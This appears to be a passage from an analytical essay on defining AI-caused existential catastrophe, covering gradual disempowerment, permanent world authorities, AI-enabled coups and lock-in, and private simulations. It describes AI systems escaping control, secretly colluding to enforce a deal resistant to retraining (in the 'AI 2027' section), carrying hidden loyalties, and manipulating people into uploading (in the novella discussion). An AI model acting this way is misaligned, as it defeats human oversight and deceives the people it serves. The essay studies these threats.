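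This seems right about the next few years, and it makes a smooth handover less likely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to resist, and propose ways to strengthen human influence, but opposition plays only a small part in their account. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If their argument is correct, people would have the most power to resist early on, when the handover had done little visible harm, and would have lost much of it by the time everyone could see the problem. So it may be unwise to wait, even if the process takes decades.

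### When AI becomes the main force

Forecasters have tried to estimate when the handover would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study that brought 22 people together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were all experts suggested by the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

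The discussion changed the forecasts little. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A prosperous world in which humans had handed everything over to AI would not count.

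A separate question did cover that world. It asked participants in what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI also had to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

If the concerned group typically expected displacement by 2045 but gave only a 20% chance of extinction or collapse by 2100, many of its members must have expected AI to displace humans without either happening by then. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that not every participant would consider displacement bad.

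The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This question covered a longer period and also included milder outcomes, so the answers don't show which change narrowed the gap.

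Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that he couldn't tell what the displacement question covered. He asked whether it included humans who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, humans who slowly enhance themselves until they become AIs, and humans who carefully choose aligned AI successors to control their resources. He found the responses hard to interpret because people who agreed about how powerful AI would become might still answer differently if they read the question differently.

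The objection makes it unclear what either date means. But a gap of 405 years is probably too large to come mainly from the wording, especially since the groups in the study also disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant field. Greenblatt's examples are more useful for showing what people might mean by losing control.

### Choice, reversal and service

AI makes the decisions that shape the world in all three of Greenblatt's futures and in the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which competition pushes humans aside. The four futures differ in whether people chose the handover, whether they could reverse it, and whether the AI still acts for human interests.

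| Version | Chosen? | Reversible? | Does the AI serve human interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans follow good AI advisers | Yes, one decision at a time | Yes, while people can still judge and reject the advice | Yes |
| Humans merge with AI | Perhaps, one enhancement at a time | For some individuals early on, but probably not for humanity | Depends on whether the merged beings still count as human |
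| Humans choose AI heirs | Yes, at least by those who do the choosing | No, once the heirs control the resources | Only if people chose well |
| AI outcompetes humans | People choose the steps but not the result | No | Only where it happens to be profitable |

A patient who always follows a doctor's advice still controls their treatment if they could refuse it. Davidson makes a similar point about AI. He says humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might get them more of what they want than their own decisions would. He thinks not handing over control to such systems could be a grave mistake.

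Kulveit responded by asking whose interests the AI would serve. If the AI systems in the American government serve the government as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that no person really made. If they serve the president personally, the country could turn into a dictatorship. Either system could be aligned in the sense that it does what its principal wants, and citizens would have good reason to object to both.

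Good advice can also become hard to refuse. After fifty years of following AI advice, people might still have the legal right to dismiss their advisers but no longer know how to run a power grid, or even tell a good plan from a bad one. They could take back control only by accepting blackouts and shortages. Whether the loss of control counts as reversible depends on how much hardship one thinks people could bear.

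If people merge with AI, there may be no moment at which humans stop being in charge. Someone who adds a memory implant at thirty and a faster artificial visual system at fifty is presumably still the same person, and still has a vote. It is unclear how the control criterion applies here, because it doesn't specify how much a human can change and still be human. People may also be pressured into merging. If employers hired only enhanced workers, people who didn't want an implant might have to choose between getting one and living in poverty, which is close to being outcompeted.

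Choosing AI heirs is deliberately irreversible, but that alone doesn't make it a catastrophe, since people make many good decisions they can't undo, such as having children. A stronger objection is that those who choose would also be deciding for people who disagreed or weren't born yet. Even a fair vote would bind the losing side forever, because they couldn't reverse the result at a later election.

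Only the outcompeted humans clearly fail all three tests. None of them chose the result, and most might have voted against it. In a sense they did choose each step toward it, since every manager who replaced a human team had a reason and every customer who preferred the cheaper product was free to buy another.

Reversibility matters most under the control criterion, because a permanent loss of the power to decide counts as a catastrophe. Under the value criterion, what the AI does matters more, so a permanent handover to excellent advisers or heirs might be among the best outcomes available. Consent isn't decisive under either criterion. Ord counted some dystopias that people choose as existential catastrophes, but someone who thinks people are entitled to give up power might disagree with him about a handover to heirs.

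### A definition about systems

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, uses "loss of control" more narrowly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the term as covering hypothetical situations in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control could be expensive or impossible. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, such situations may arise if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

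A gradual handover does not require either ability. The report's definition, like the EU code's, concerns control of particular systems. Under that definition, there would be no loss of control if the AI systems that outcompeted humans all obeyed some company, even though no person could use that control differently without losing to competitors.

The report also covers the slower danger. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it lists threats to human autonomy under "systemic risks", along with effects on the job market. This grouping is reasonable, because a company can test whether its model evades oversight but not whether a civilisation still governs itself. But it can mislead readers who look only at the entry on loss of control. Computer Weekly reports the experts' conclusion that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control. They reached that conclusion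 before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and it was never evidence against a gradual handover, which could begin with systems that do exactly as they're told.

### Catastrophes without a date

Ord wrote that he meant catastrophe in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this as typical of what she calls the decisive view, that an existential catastrophe from AI would be abrupt, like a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. She contrasts it with an accumulative view, that smaller harms build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

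Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too divided to cooperate drift into war. A society not already weakened in these ways might have survived the blackout. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is so tightly connected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere.

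Researchers sometimes group Kasirzadeh's scenario with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as less severe disruptions building up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, and illustrates it with people losing their jobs to AI until they can't afford to live. But Kasirzadeh's catastrophe happens at a specific time, even though its causes build up over years. In the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, the power might stay on and the economy might keep growing, with no blackout to mark when the catastrophe happened.

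If a catastrophe has to be a single decisive event, humanity could lose nearly everything through a gradual handover without a catastrophe. Greaves's test has a similar difficulty, because it measures how much expected value an event removes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the handover removes 3% of the future's remaining expected value each year. No single year comes close to the threshold at α = 0.5, but the first 23 years together remove just over half of the value (0.97^23 ≈ 0.496) and meet it. At α = 0.9, it takes 76 years. Whether the handover counts as a catastrophe then depends on whether one treats several decades of business decisions as one event.

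The test also depends on what people already expected. For someone who was certain the handover would happen, it would remove no expected value and so could not be an existential catastrophe. An optimist who had thought it unlikely could count the same handover as one. It would be odd for a disaster to stop being a disaster because somebody expected it, so anyone who applies the test here probably has to compare the handover with a future in which it doesn't happen.

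Another approach is to date the catastrophe to the point of no return, after which people could no longer take back control. This fits the control criterion well, and it agrees with Bostrom's remark that near-term choices may settle whether a slow decline happens much later. But people may still be able to take back control long after it has become unrealistic to expect that they will. For example, if reversing the handover in 2060 required every major country to give up half its income at once, it would still be possible but very unlikely.

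Kulveit and colleagues leave it to further research to determine where such thresholds lie. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures could show that human influence was shrinking, but not how much influence people need to keep in order to recover what they have lost. The surest way to find out would be to try to take a large decision back from the AI systems, but people would have little reason to try if those systems served them well.

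## One permanent world authority

In this case, a single authority rules the whole world and uses AI to make sure that nothing can ever remove it, so the rest of humanity can never choose a different system. The authority might be a dictator, a committee, an elected parliament or an AI. This differs from a gradual handover, in which people lose control without anyone setting out to rule them.

A permanent world authority need not kill anyone, so it is not a catastrophe under the extinction criterion. Under the control criterion, a dictatorship is a catastrophe because it takes the power to decide away from nearly everyone, but a world parliament with free elections is not, because voters keep that power. Under the value criterion, it depends on how the authority rules. Writers on existential risk often use a permanent world dictatorship as their example of a catastrophe that people survive.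 They disagree about whether it is catastrophic because it is permanent or because it is a bad government.

### Singletons

Bostrom calls such an authority a "singleton", the mathematical term for a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation and the allocation of land. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space were within reach.

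The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well. A world democracy, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine could all be singletons. People living under one could pursue their own aims, as they do in a liberal democracy. A ruling machine might enforce only a few background rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, so discreetly that people hardly noticed. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton with no government, in which everyone follows the same moral code and enforces it on everyone else.

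All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no country dares to leave. In an online message, Bostrom (1998) linked singletons to global efficiency because a singleton would not allow a wasteful race to colonise space. He added that the concept does not specify what goal the singleton pursues efficiently. A regime that efficiently turned every planet into monuments to its founder would still count as an efficient singleton.

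Bostrom thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because people have organised into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states. But a singleton need not fix anything forever. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions of the term. Under the one by the physicist Jess Riedel, values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. A world parliament that changed direction after every election would be a singleton without locked-in values.

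### How AI could make rule permanent

No government has come close to lasting forever. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine why past regimes fell or changed and argue that AI could remove each cause. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

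| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might stop mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world authority has no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Communist regimes changed course under new leaders | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop human rulers from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The authority could be too far ahead for any invention to help its opponents, or could stop research |
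| Coups and revolts | Soldiers joined a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers |

The evidence is mixed on how much ageing limits dictatorships. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right. Regimes that outlive their founders often change, but many dictators lose power long before old age, and one who didn't age would still need loyal guards.

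A regime that wants to last also has to preserve its goals. A written constitution can't settle questions that its writers never considered, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds. The founders could discuss thousands of unusual cases with an AI until its judgments matched theirs. The regime could then start a fresh copy for each difficult decision. Copies can also correct each other's errors. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This calculation fails if one accident damages every copy, so the regime would also keep them on different continents.

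Making AI systems loyal is harder, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that advanced AI does what its makers intend. But a world authority would face an easier problem than a company does today. It would only need systems about as capable as humans, and it could spend decades testing them and forbid everyone else to build better ones. If the problem still proved too hard, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

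Loyal systems might still drift from their original goals as they learned about the world. The regime could regularly reset them to a state it had tested, or present the same facts to several copies in different orders and check that the copies agreed. If an argument kept changing the systems' views, the regime could ban it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that feared drift enough could halt progress in philosophy altogether. They are less certain about loyalty and drift than about storing goals or defending a dominant institution.

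As an extreme defence, the regime could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If it kept falling at even the slowest of those rates, the cost after thirty years would be about 3% of 2022 output. The regime might also need much less surveillance, just enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

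In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called lock-in a weak point in his case that this century could shape the very long-term future, and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues' *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its argument about defeating opponents assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Their main remaining uncertainty about that argument is cybersecurity, since a hack that a divided world would survive might bring down a centralised one. They conclude that, if aliens don't interfere, it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

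### Who ends up ruling

Because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse, seizing a country would take far fewer people. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, discusses three ways in which this could put a few people in power:

- In a military coup, the new ruler is whoever can turn the country's existing forces, by then largely automated, against its government. This could be a general or the head of state.
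- A private group could build its own AI-controlled forces. The leaders of an AI company might then rule without ever having held public office.
- An elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on power, and simply never leave.

Davidson also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems during development. Someone other than the visible ruler might then hold the real power. For example, a president might seize power with systems that appeared to obey him but would obey an engineer if the two gave conflicting orders.

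Each of these routes leads to control of a country, so whoever took it would still have to conquer the other powers or make a deal with them. Finnveden and colleagues think AI might make deals easier, because governments that distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise forever. A permanent authority could therefore begin with a treaty that every government signed willingly, though later generations would have no more say in it than if it had begun with a coup.

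### Whether permanence is itself the catastrophe

People who think permanence itself is the catastrophe can draw on Bostrom's main worry about singletons, which is that a world authority could adopt a ruinous policy with no better-run country to compare it with. When one country adopts such a policy, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to places that do better. Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

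This argument applies to well-meaning rulers too. If a world government had made its laws permanent in 1700, slavery might still be legal today, even if its lawmakers had believed those laws were just. Nobody can be sure that present-day morality is free of comparable mistakes.

The opposing view is that a permanent world authority is a catastrophe only if it rules badly, and that having no single authority may be worse than having one. Independent powers can destroy each other in a war or ruin themselves preparing for one. They may also have to adopt whatever way of life competes best, however miserable it is. Bostrom added that a singleton created in advance might stop one state or company from using a technological lead to take everything for itself.

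A world without a single authority could also become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups colonising space in different directions until global coordination becomes impossible forever. If those groups later went to war, nobody could create an authority to stop them. They also argue that some permanence may be good, because people might want to guarantee basic rights or prevent anyone from locking in bad values later.

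Whether permanence makes the future worse depends largely on whether later changes would be improvements. Suppose a new world authority is equally likely to be good, which makes the future worth 100, or bad, which makes it worth 0. If the authority is permanent, the expected value is 50. If people would eventually replace half of the bad authorities with good ones and keep all the good ones, the expected value rises to 75. But if half of the good authorities would also turn bad, it falls back to 50. So anyone who thinks permanence makes the future worse on average has to either expect people to correct mistakes more often than they make new ones or value self-government for its own sake.

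One compromise is an institution that only a few chosen processes can change, such as voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues think this could plausibly be good. Such an authority could make revolution impossible and still have to change its policies when voters demanded it. But its founders could make a lasting mistake in the rules for change. If they allowed only biological humans to vote, and AI systems turned out to be conscious, those systems would have to rely on human voters to give them a say.

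In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) count a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. But they also point out that a world under a permanent dictator could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. They doubt that dictators would reliably come to want what is good. A dictator might refuse to learn what is morally valuable so as not to change his mind.

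They recommend postponing irreversible decisions where possible and improving those that can't wait. For example, major treaties could expire unless governments renewed them, and the institutions that govern AGI could be designed so that no country or company dominates them. Both sides of the dispute could support these measures, but they would be more likely to disagree about a world government that prevented extinction while making the future slightly worse. MacAskill and Assadi give a numerical example of this case.

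### The committee in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. In the better one, the American government combines the country's leading AI projects under an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Superintelligent AI obeys the committee. Within a few years poverty is over, new medicines arrive every week, and China has become a democracy after a bloodless coup that the AI systems arranged. Countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

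The committee could interfere in the 2028 presidential election but mostly doesn't. The scenario leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power. If it decided to end democracy, it could probably keep that power indefinitely.

Someone who judges this future by how people live can call it a success, and the forecast's own summary describes the committee's rule as largely good for the world. But at most twenty people hold power over everyone else, and nobody could have stopped them if they had wanted something worse, which matters to anyone who judges the future by who decides. *The AI Race We're Not Prepared to Lose Or Win* (2025), a blog post about the scenario, calls the concentration of power unprecedented and criticizes the lack of serious democratic debate about its terms. One blog post is little evidence of how readers in general react, but the disagreement here is about values,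 because everyone is judging the same story.

The forecasters have said they don't recommend this ending as a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. If that worked, a good future would depend less on who happened to be on a committee.

One part of the ending is permanent whatever the committee does. China's AI secretly cares nothing for China and makes a deal with the American AI for a share of the resources in space. The two systems design a third AI to enforce the deal regardless of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The public celebrates what it takes to be an ordinary peace treaty. Even if full democracy returned, voters could not undo the deal, and most would not know it existed.

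### A lock-in that the public doesn't know about

Greaves uses a secret of this kind to test definitions of existential catastrophe. In her example, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI has already made its rule permanent. The question is whether the catastrophe happens when the dictators seize power or when the public discovers that their rule is permanent.

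Greaves places it at the seizure, but one natural way to apply the expected-value definition makes the discovery a catastrophe as well.

Suppose the future is worth 100 if people overthrow the regime, and 0 if the regime is permanent or humanity dies out. On the public's evidence, there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and if it isn't, people will overthrow it. The expected value is therefore 90. Of 10,000 equally likely worlds that fit this evidence, the regime is permanent in 1,000, and in 500 of those, people find convincing proof that it is permanent. People also find equally convincing but false proof in nine of the other 9,000 worlds.

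Conditioning means keeping only the worlds in which the event happens. Conditioning on the discovery leaves 509 worlds, and the regime is permanent in 500 of them. The expected value of the future falls by about 88, to less than 2. That drop is more than 90% of the loss extinction would cause, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even on Greaves's stricter threshold. Yet the value fell only because conditioning removed nearly all the worlds in which there was still hope.

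Greaves's own test uses counterfactual reasoning, which means keeping all 10,000 worlds and working out what would happen in each if people found the proof. In the 9,000 worlds where the resistance was going to win, people would have false evidence that the regime was permanent, but the regime would be no stronger. If people kept fighting, the expected value would still be 90, so the discovery would not be a catastrophe.

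However, the discovery would do real damage if the false proof made people give up, and counterfactual reasoning would include that damage. If every resistance movement disbanded, the expected value would fall from 90 to 0, and the discovery would be an existential catastrophe.

Greaves compares the choice between the two methods to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Leaving the $1,000 is good evidence that the closed box contains the $1 million, but it can't change what is inside. People who take both boxes for that reason are reasoning counterfactually, while those who leave the $1,000 are conditioning on their own choice.

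She doesn't think the odd verdict about the discovery is a decisive objection to conditioning. Calling the discovery a catastrophe probably wouldn't lead anyone to waste effort trying to prevent it, because people could hardly make the bad news less likely without also losing the chance of good news.

One difficulty with counterfactual reasoning is that the result depends on how one describes the seizure of power. Suppose a free future, valued at 100, had seemed certain beforehand. Given what the public knows, "a dictatorship takes power" reduces expected value only to 90, well short of a catastrophe, while "a permanent dictatorship takes power" reduces it to 0. The dictatorship's inner circle would reach 0 with either description, because they know their AI can make the dictatorship permanent.

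Greaves also considers a definition based on objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. For example, a regime with unbeatable AI has almost no chance of losing power, however hopeful its opponents are. On this definition, the catastrophe happens when the chance of recovery drops, regardless of when anyone discovers it. Greaves notes that it is hard to specify which theory of the world should determine these chances, since a description of every atom might leave no room for chance.

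The date of the catastrophe could then differ from the date of the coup. Suppose the dictators took power in 2040 but relied on human soldiers until 2050, when AI systems replaced the last of them. If those soldiers would probably have rebelled eventually, most of the loss happened in 2050, though the public may have noticed nothing unusual that year.

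## Everyone lives in a private simulation

A permanent authority could let people live in different ways by using AI to give each person a simulated world, filled with companions who suit them. In this case, nearly everyone lives in such a world. They are healthy and happy, and they seldom or never meet another human. An AI runs the computers and controls everything outside the simulations.

### A novella and a proposal

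The standard example is "Friendship Is Optimal", a 2012 work of My Little Pony fan fiction by a writer called Iceman. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about fiction, a game developer in the story builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game and gives it a single goal, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI finds a way to copy human minds into the game, a process that destroys the body. Each person becomes a pony in a private world called a shard, and CelestAI designs the shard's other inhabitants for that person's benefit.

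CelestAI can upload people only if they agree in speech or writing, but the agreement doesn't have to be informed. It gets one man drunk to make him easier to persuade, and it plays on another man's loneliness. As people leave, their jobs go undone and life outside gets worse, which gives those who remain more reason to follow. The last human on Earth dies a few decades later. CelestAI then turns the planet, and eventually whole galaxies, into computers for its simulations, killing all other life it finds, including intelligent species that don't fit its programmed definition of a human.

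Life in the shards is pleasant. People have perfect health, and after hundreds of millions of years few are bored, partly because CelestAI can edit boredom out of anyone who agrees. It lets some people die if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

Gwern Branwen's essay *MLP* reports that readers split about evenly between calling this a utopia and calling it a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that it would be hell but still better than the present world. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI*, one reader defended calling the story's world a utopia because it kept much of what they valued and they would choose it over today's, though they didn't think it was the best possible. These readers judged the shards against the present rather than against what the future could have been, which is the standard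 the value criterion uses.

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman wrote that no AI system built so far looked anything like CelestAI or pursued a fixed goal the way it does. That makes the plot less likely, but people can still disagree about how bad its ending would be.

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) proposed a similar arrangement in earnest. He divided the problem of aligning AI with human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values into something everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumed somebody would solve the first part. He thought the second was probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he suggested not attempting it. Instead, each person would have a simulated universe that fits their values, so one could live in a theocracy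 and another in a world without religion.

Users could be kings, slaves or villains in their universes, and they could undo anything they regretted. They could live as software, or keep their bodies while robots fed and cleaned them. Yampolskiy thought it would probably be best to make users forget they were in a simulation, so that their surroundings didn't come to feel unreal. He also suggested that people might visit each other's universes or share one, with a "divorce" option if they stopped getting on.

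Yampolskiy claimed that giving everyone a private simulation is better for everyone except people who want others to have less of what they value. But many harmless wishes are about other people too. Suppose a woman wants her brother to forgive her. Her universe can contain a copy of him who does, while her actual brother is still angry in his own universe. If they share a universe, they have to agree on how it should go, so the problem of combining values returns for two people. Yampolskiy accepted that a shared universe fits each person's values less well.

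### Six objections

People may dislike this future for quite different reasons, and the easiest way to distinguish those reasons is to imagine the same future with only one feature removed.

| Objection | A version without it | Criterion whose verdict could change |
|---|---|---|
| The world is simulated | Each person gets a physical planet with robot companions | Value |
| People live apart from other humans | Everyone shares one simulated world | Value and perhaps control |
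| The companions may feel nothing | The companions are conscious | Value |
| People don't know they are in a simulation | The AI tells them and lets them remember | Value and perhaps control |
| The AI engineered their consent | People agreed after years of honest debate | None |
| Nobody can leave | Anyone can return to a body on Earth | Control, if those who return can overrule the AI |

All three criteria judge the future people end up in, so engineered consent doesn't affect whether an outcome counts as catastrophic, though many readers find it the most disturbing part of the novella. A future that began with a drunk man saying yes is as catastrophic as the same future after a fair referendum. Someone who objects to the trickery is objecting to a wrong done to the people who were there.

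An exit makes less difference than it might seem. In the novella, there is no Earth to return to. Even if CelestAI had preserved it, the people who returned would have no more control than people a ruling AI leaves in the solar system. An exit is also useless to people who have forgotten there is an outside, so Yampolskiy's plan to make users forget would weaken any right they had to leave.

Isolation can also weaken people's control over the AI. People in eight billion separate worlds can't argue with one another, organise or make joint demands of the AI, even if each of them knows the truth and wants things to change.

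None of the six objections affects whether the scenario counts as extinction, because that depends on what the inhabitants are. If people keep their bodies and go on having children, humanity survives. In the novella, *Homo sapiens* has died out, but under Greaves's wording this does not count as extinction as long as the uploaded minds are intelligent and can feel. If they feel nothing, CelestAI would have killed everyone who agreed to be uploaded.

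### The experience machine

The best-known argument that a simulated life is missing something comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Other people could plug in too, so readers wouldn't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also don't want to be confined to a reality that humans have made up.

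Nozick was arguing against hedonism about welfare, the view that a life goes well for the person living it only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) sets out the argument. The machine provides far more pleasure and far less pain than a typical life, so if hedonism were true, anyone would be better off inside it. If they would not be, well-being must depend on something besides pleasure and pain.

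A hedonist can answer that refusing the machine shows only what people want. People often want things that don't make their own lives better, as when a parent gives up an easy life for a child. Wanting contact with reality could be like that. It could also be a habit people acquired because, in real life, those who lose touch with reality usually end up miserable.

The hedonist may also say that people refuse for reasons other than valuing reality, such as worrying that the machine will break down or disliking the idea of leaving the life they know. Experimenters have tested this psychological claim.

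### Entering and leaving the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine being told that they had been in an experience machine all along because its operators had connected the wrong person. They could stay, and the operators would erase their memory of the conversation, or they could return to their real lives. He told different students different things about what those lives were like.

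| Life outside the machine | Share who chose to leave |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality above nearly everything else, most of these students should have wanted to leave. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer what one already has, which would lead people to decline both to enter the machine and to leave it. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still holds that the usual reading of the thought experiment is wrong and mentions risk aversion as another possible influence.

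The samples were small. If the three groups were the same size, 13 students in the first group chose to leave, 3 in the second and 12 in the third. The group told about a fortune in Monaco and the group given no information therefore differed by one student.

Besides swapping which life is familiar, the reversed question changes whom a person would leave behind. *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), a blog post, points out that it removes the worry about abandoning people outside who depend on you. But it adds a similar worry about leaving the machine, because someone who leaves loses everybody they have ever known. A student who chose to stay may have done so out of attachment to someone, such as their mother. The philosopher Basil Smith criticised the study partly for this reason, and his own experiments suggested that the imbalance makes status quo bias look stronger than it is.

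About half the students would give up everything familiar for a life they knew nothing about. Status quo bias alone would have led them to keep the life they had. These students may have cared about reality, although some might just have been curious.

In Weijers's (2014) *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 84% of participants given Nozick's original scenario were against plugging in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Weijers also wrote his own version, in which he tried to remove as many distractions as possible. Participants judged the case of a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Asked what would be best for the stranger from then on, ignoring the effects on anyone else, about 55% chose the machine.

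The stranger has no single status quo to protect, and participants had nothing of their own to lose. The question also changed, from what one would choose to what would be best for someone. The new question is a fairer test of hedonism, since hedonism is a theory about what is good for people. But because the question changed, we can't attribute the whole shift to removing bias. Weijers concluded that the revised scenario neither refutes nor supports theories on which well-being depends only on a person's mental states.

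Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, later gave participants a short version of the scenario, and 71% preferred reality, so the original reaction held up well. They also replaced the machine with two pills, one that produced pleasant experiences and one that improved how people functioned. People were more willing to take the pills than to enter the machine, which suggests that part of the aversion is to the tank and the wires.

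Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, apply these results to two premises of Nozick's argument. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when told to ignore their duties to others. The second is that the best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The experiments give good reason to doubt both. But hedonism could be false even if this argument against it fails, and no survey can show whether the people who prefer reality are right to. Some philosophers would add that undergraduates are poor judges of thought experiments, and that trained philosophers would be less easily swayed.

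These findings make opinion polls unreliable evidence about private simulations. Most people today would probably tell a pollster that they oppose moving everyone into one, partly because they are used to the world they have. A century later, most of the inhabitants might say they don't want to come out. Neither poll result would show which life is better. It also wouldn't prove much if the AI kept an exit open and hardly anyone used it.

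### Chalmers on virtual worlds

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are real, whereas Nozick's argument treats life in the machine as a kind of illusion. On Chalmers's view, a virtual tree is a real object made of digital information. It affects other things, it stays where it is when nobody is looking, and people can be right or wrong about it. Someone who had unknowingly spent their whole life in a simulation would still be correct to believe that there was a tree in the garden, and would be mistaken only about what trees are ultimately made of.

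Chalmers also thinks that virtual worlds differ from Nozick's machine. The machine plays experiences that somebody programmed beforehand, while a person in a virtual world makes choices that affect what happens next. A woman who founds a virtual town has really founded something. He concludes that people can live good and meaningful lives in virtual worlds, though he allows that such worlds may lack some things people value, such as contact with nature.

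If Chalmers is right, the first objection in the table mostly disappears. Not everyone may agree, since some people care about the physical world in particular and would feel cheated by a perfect digital copy of a mountain. But the version with private planets suggests that much of the unease has another source, because living on a planet with real rock and weather still seems lonely if it is populated by robots that feel nothing.

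Chalmers's argument doesn't help with the loneliness. It shows that a simulated friend is a real process in a computer, but not that the process is a friend. If it has no feelings, the person who confides in it is as alone as someone talking to a very good recording, and their belief that it cares about them is false, unlike their belief about the tree. The virtual lives that Chalmers finds most clearly worthwhile include other conscious people.

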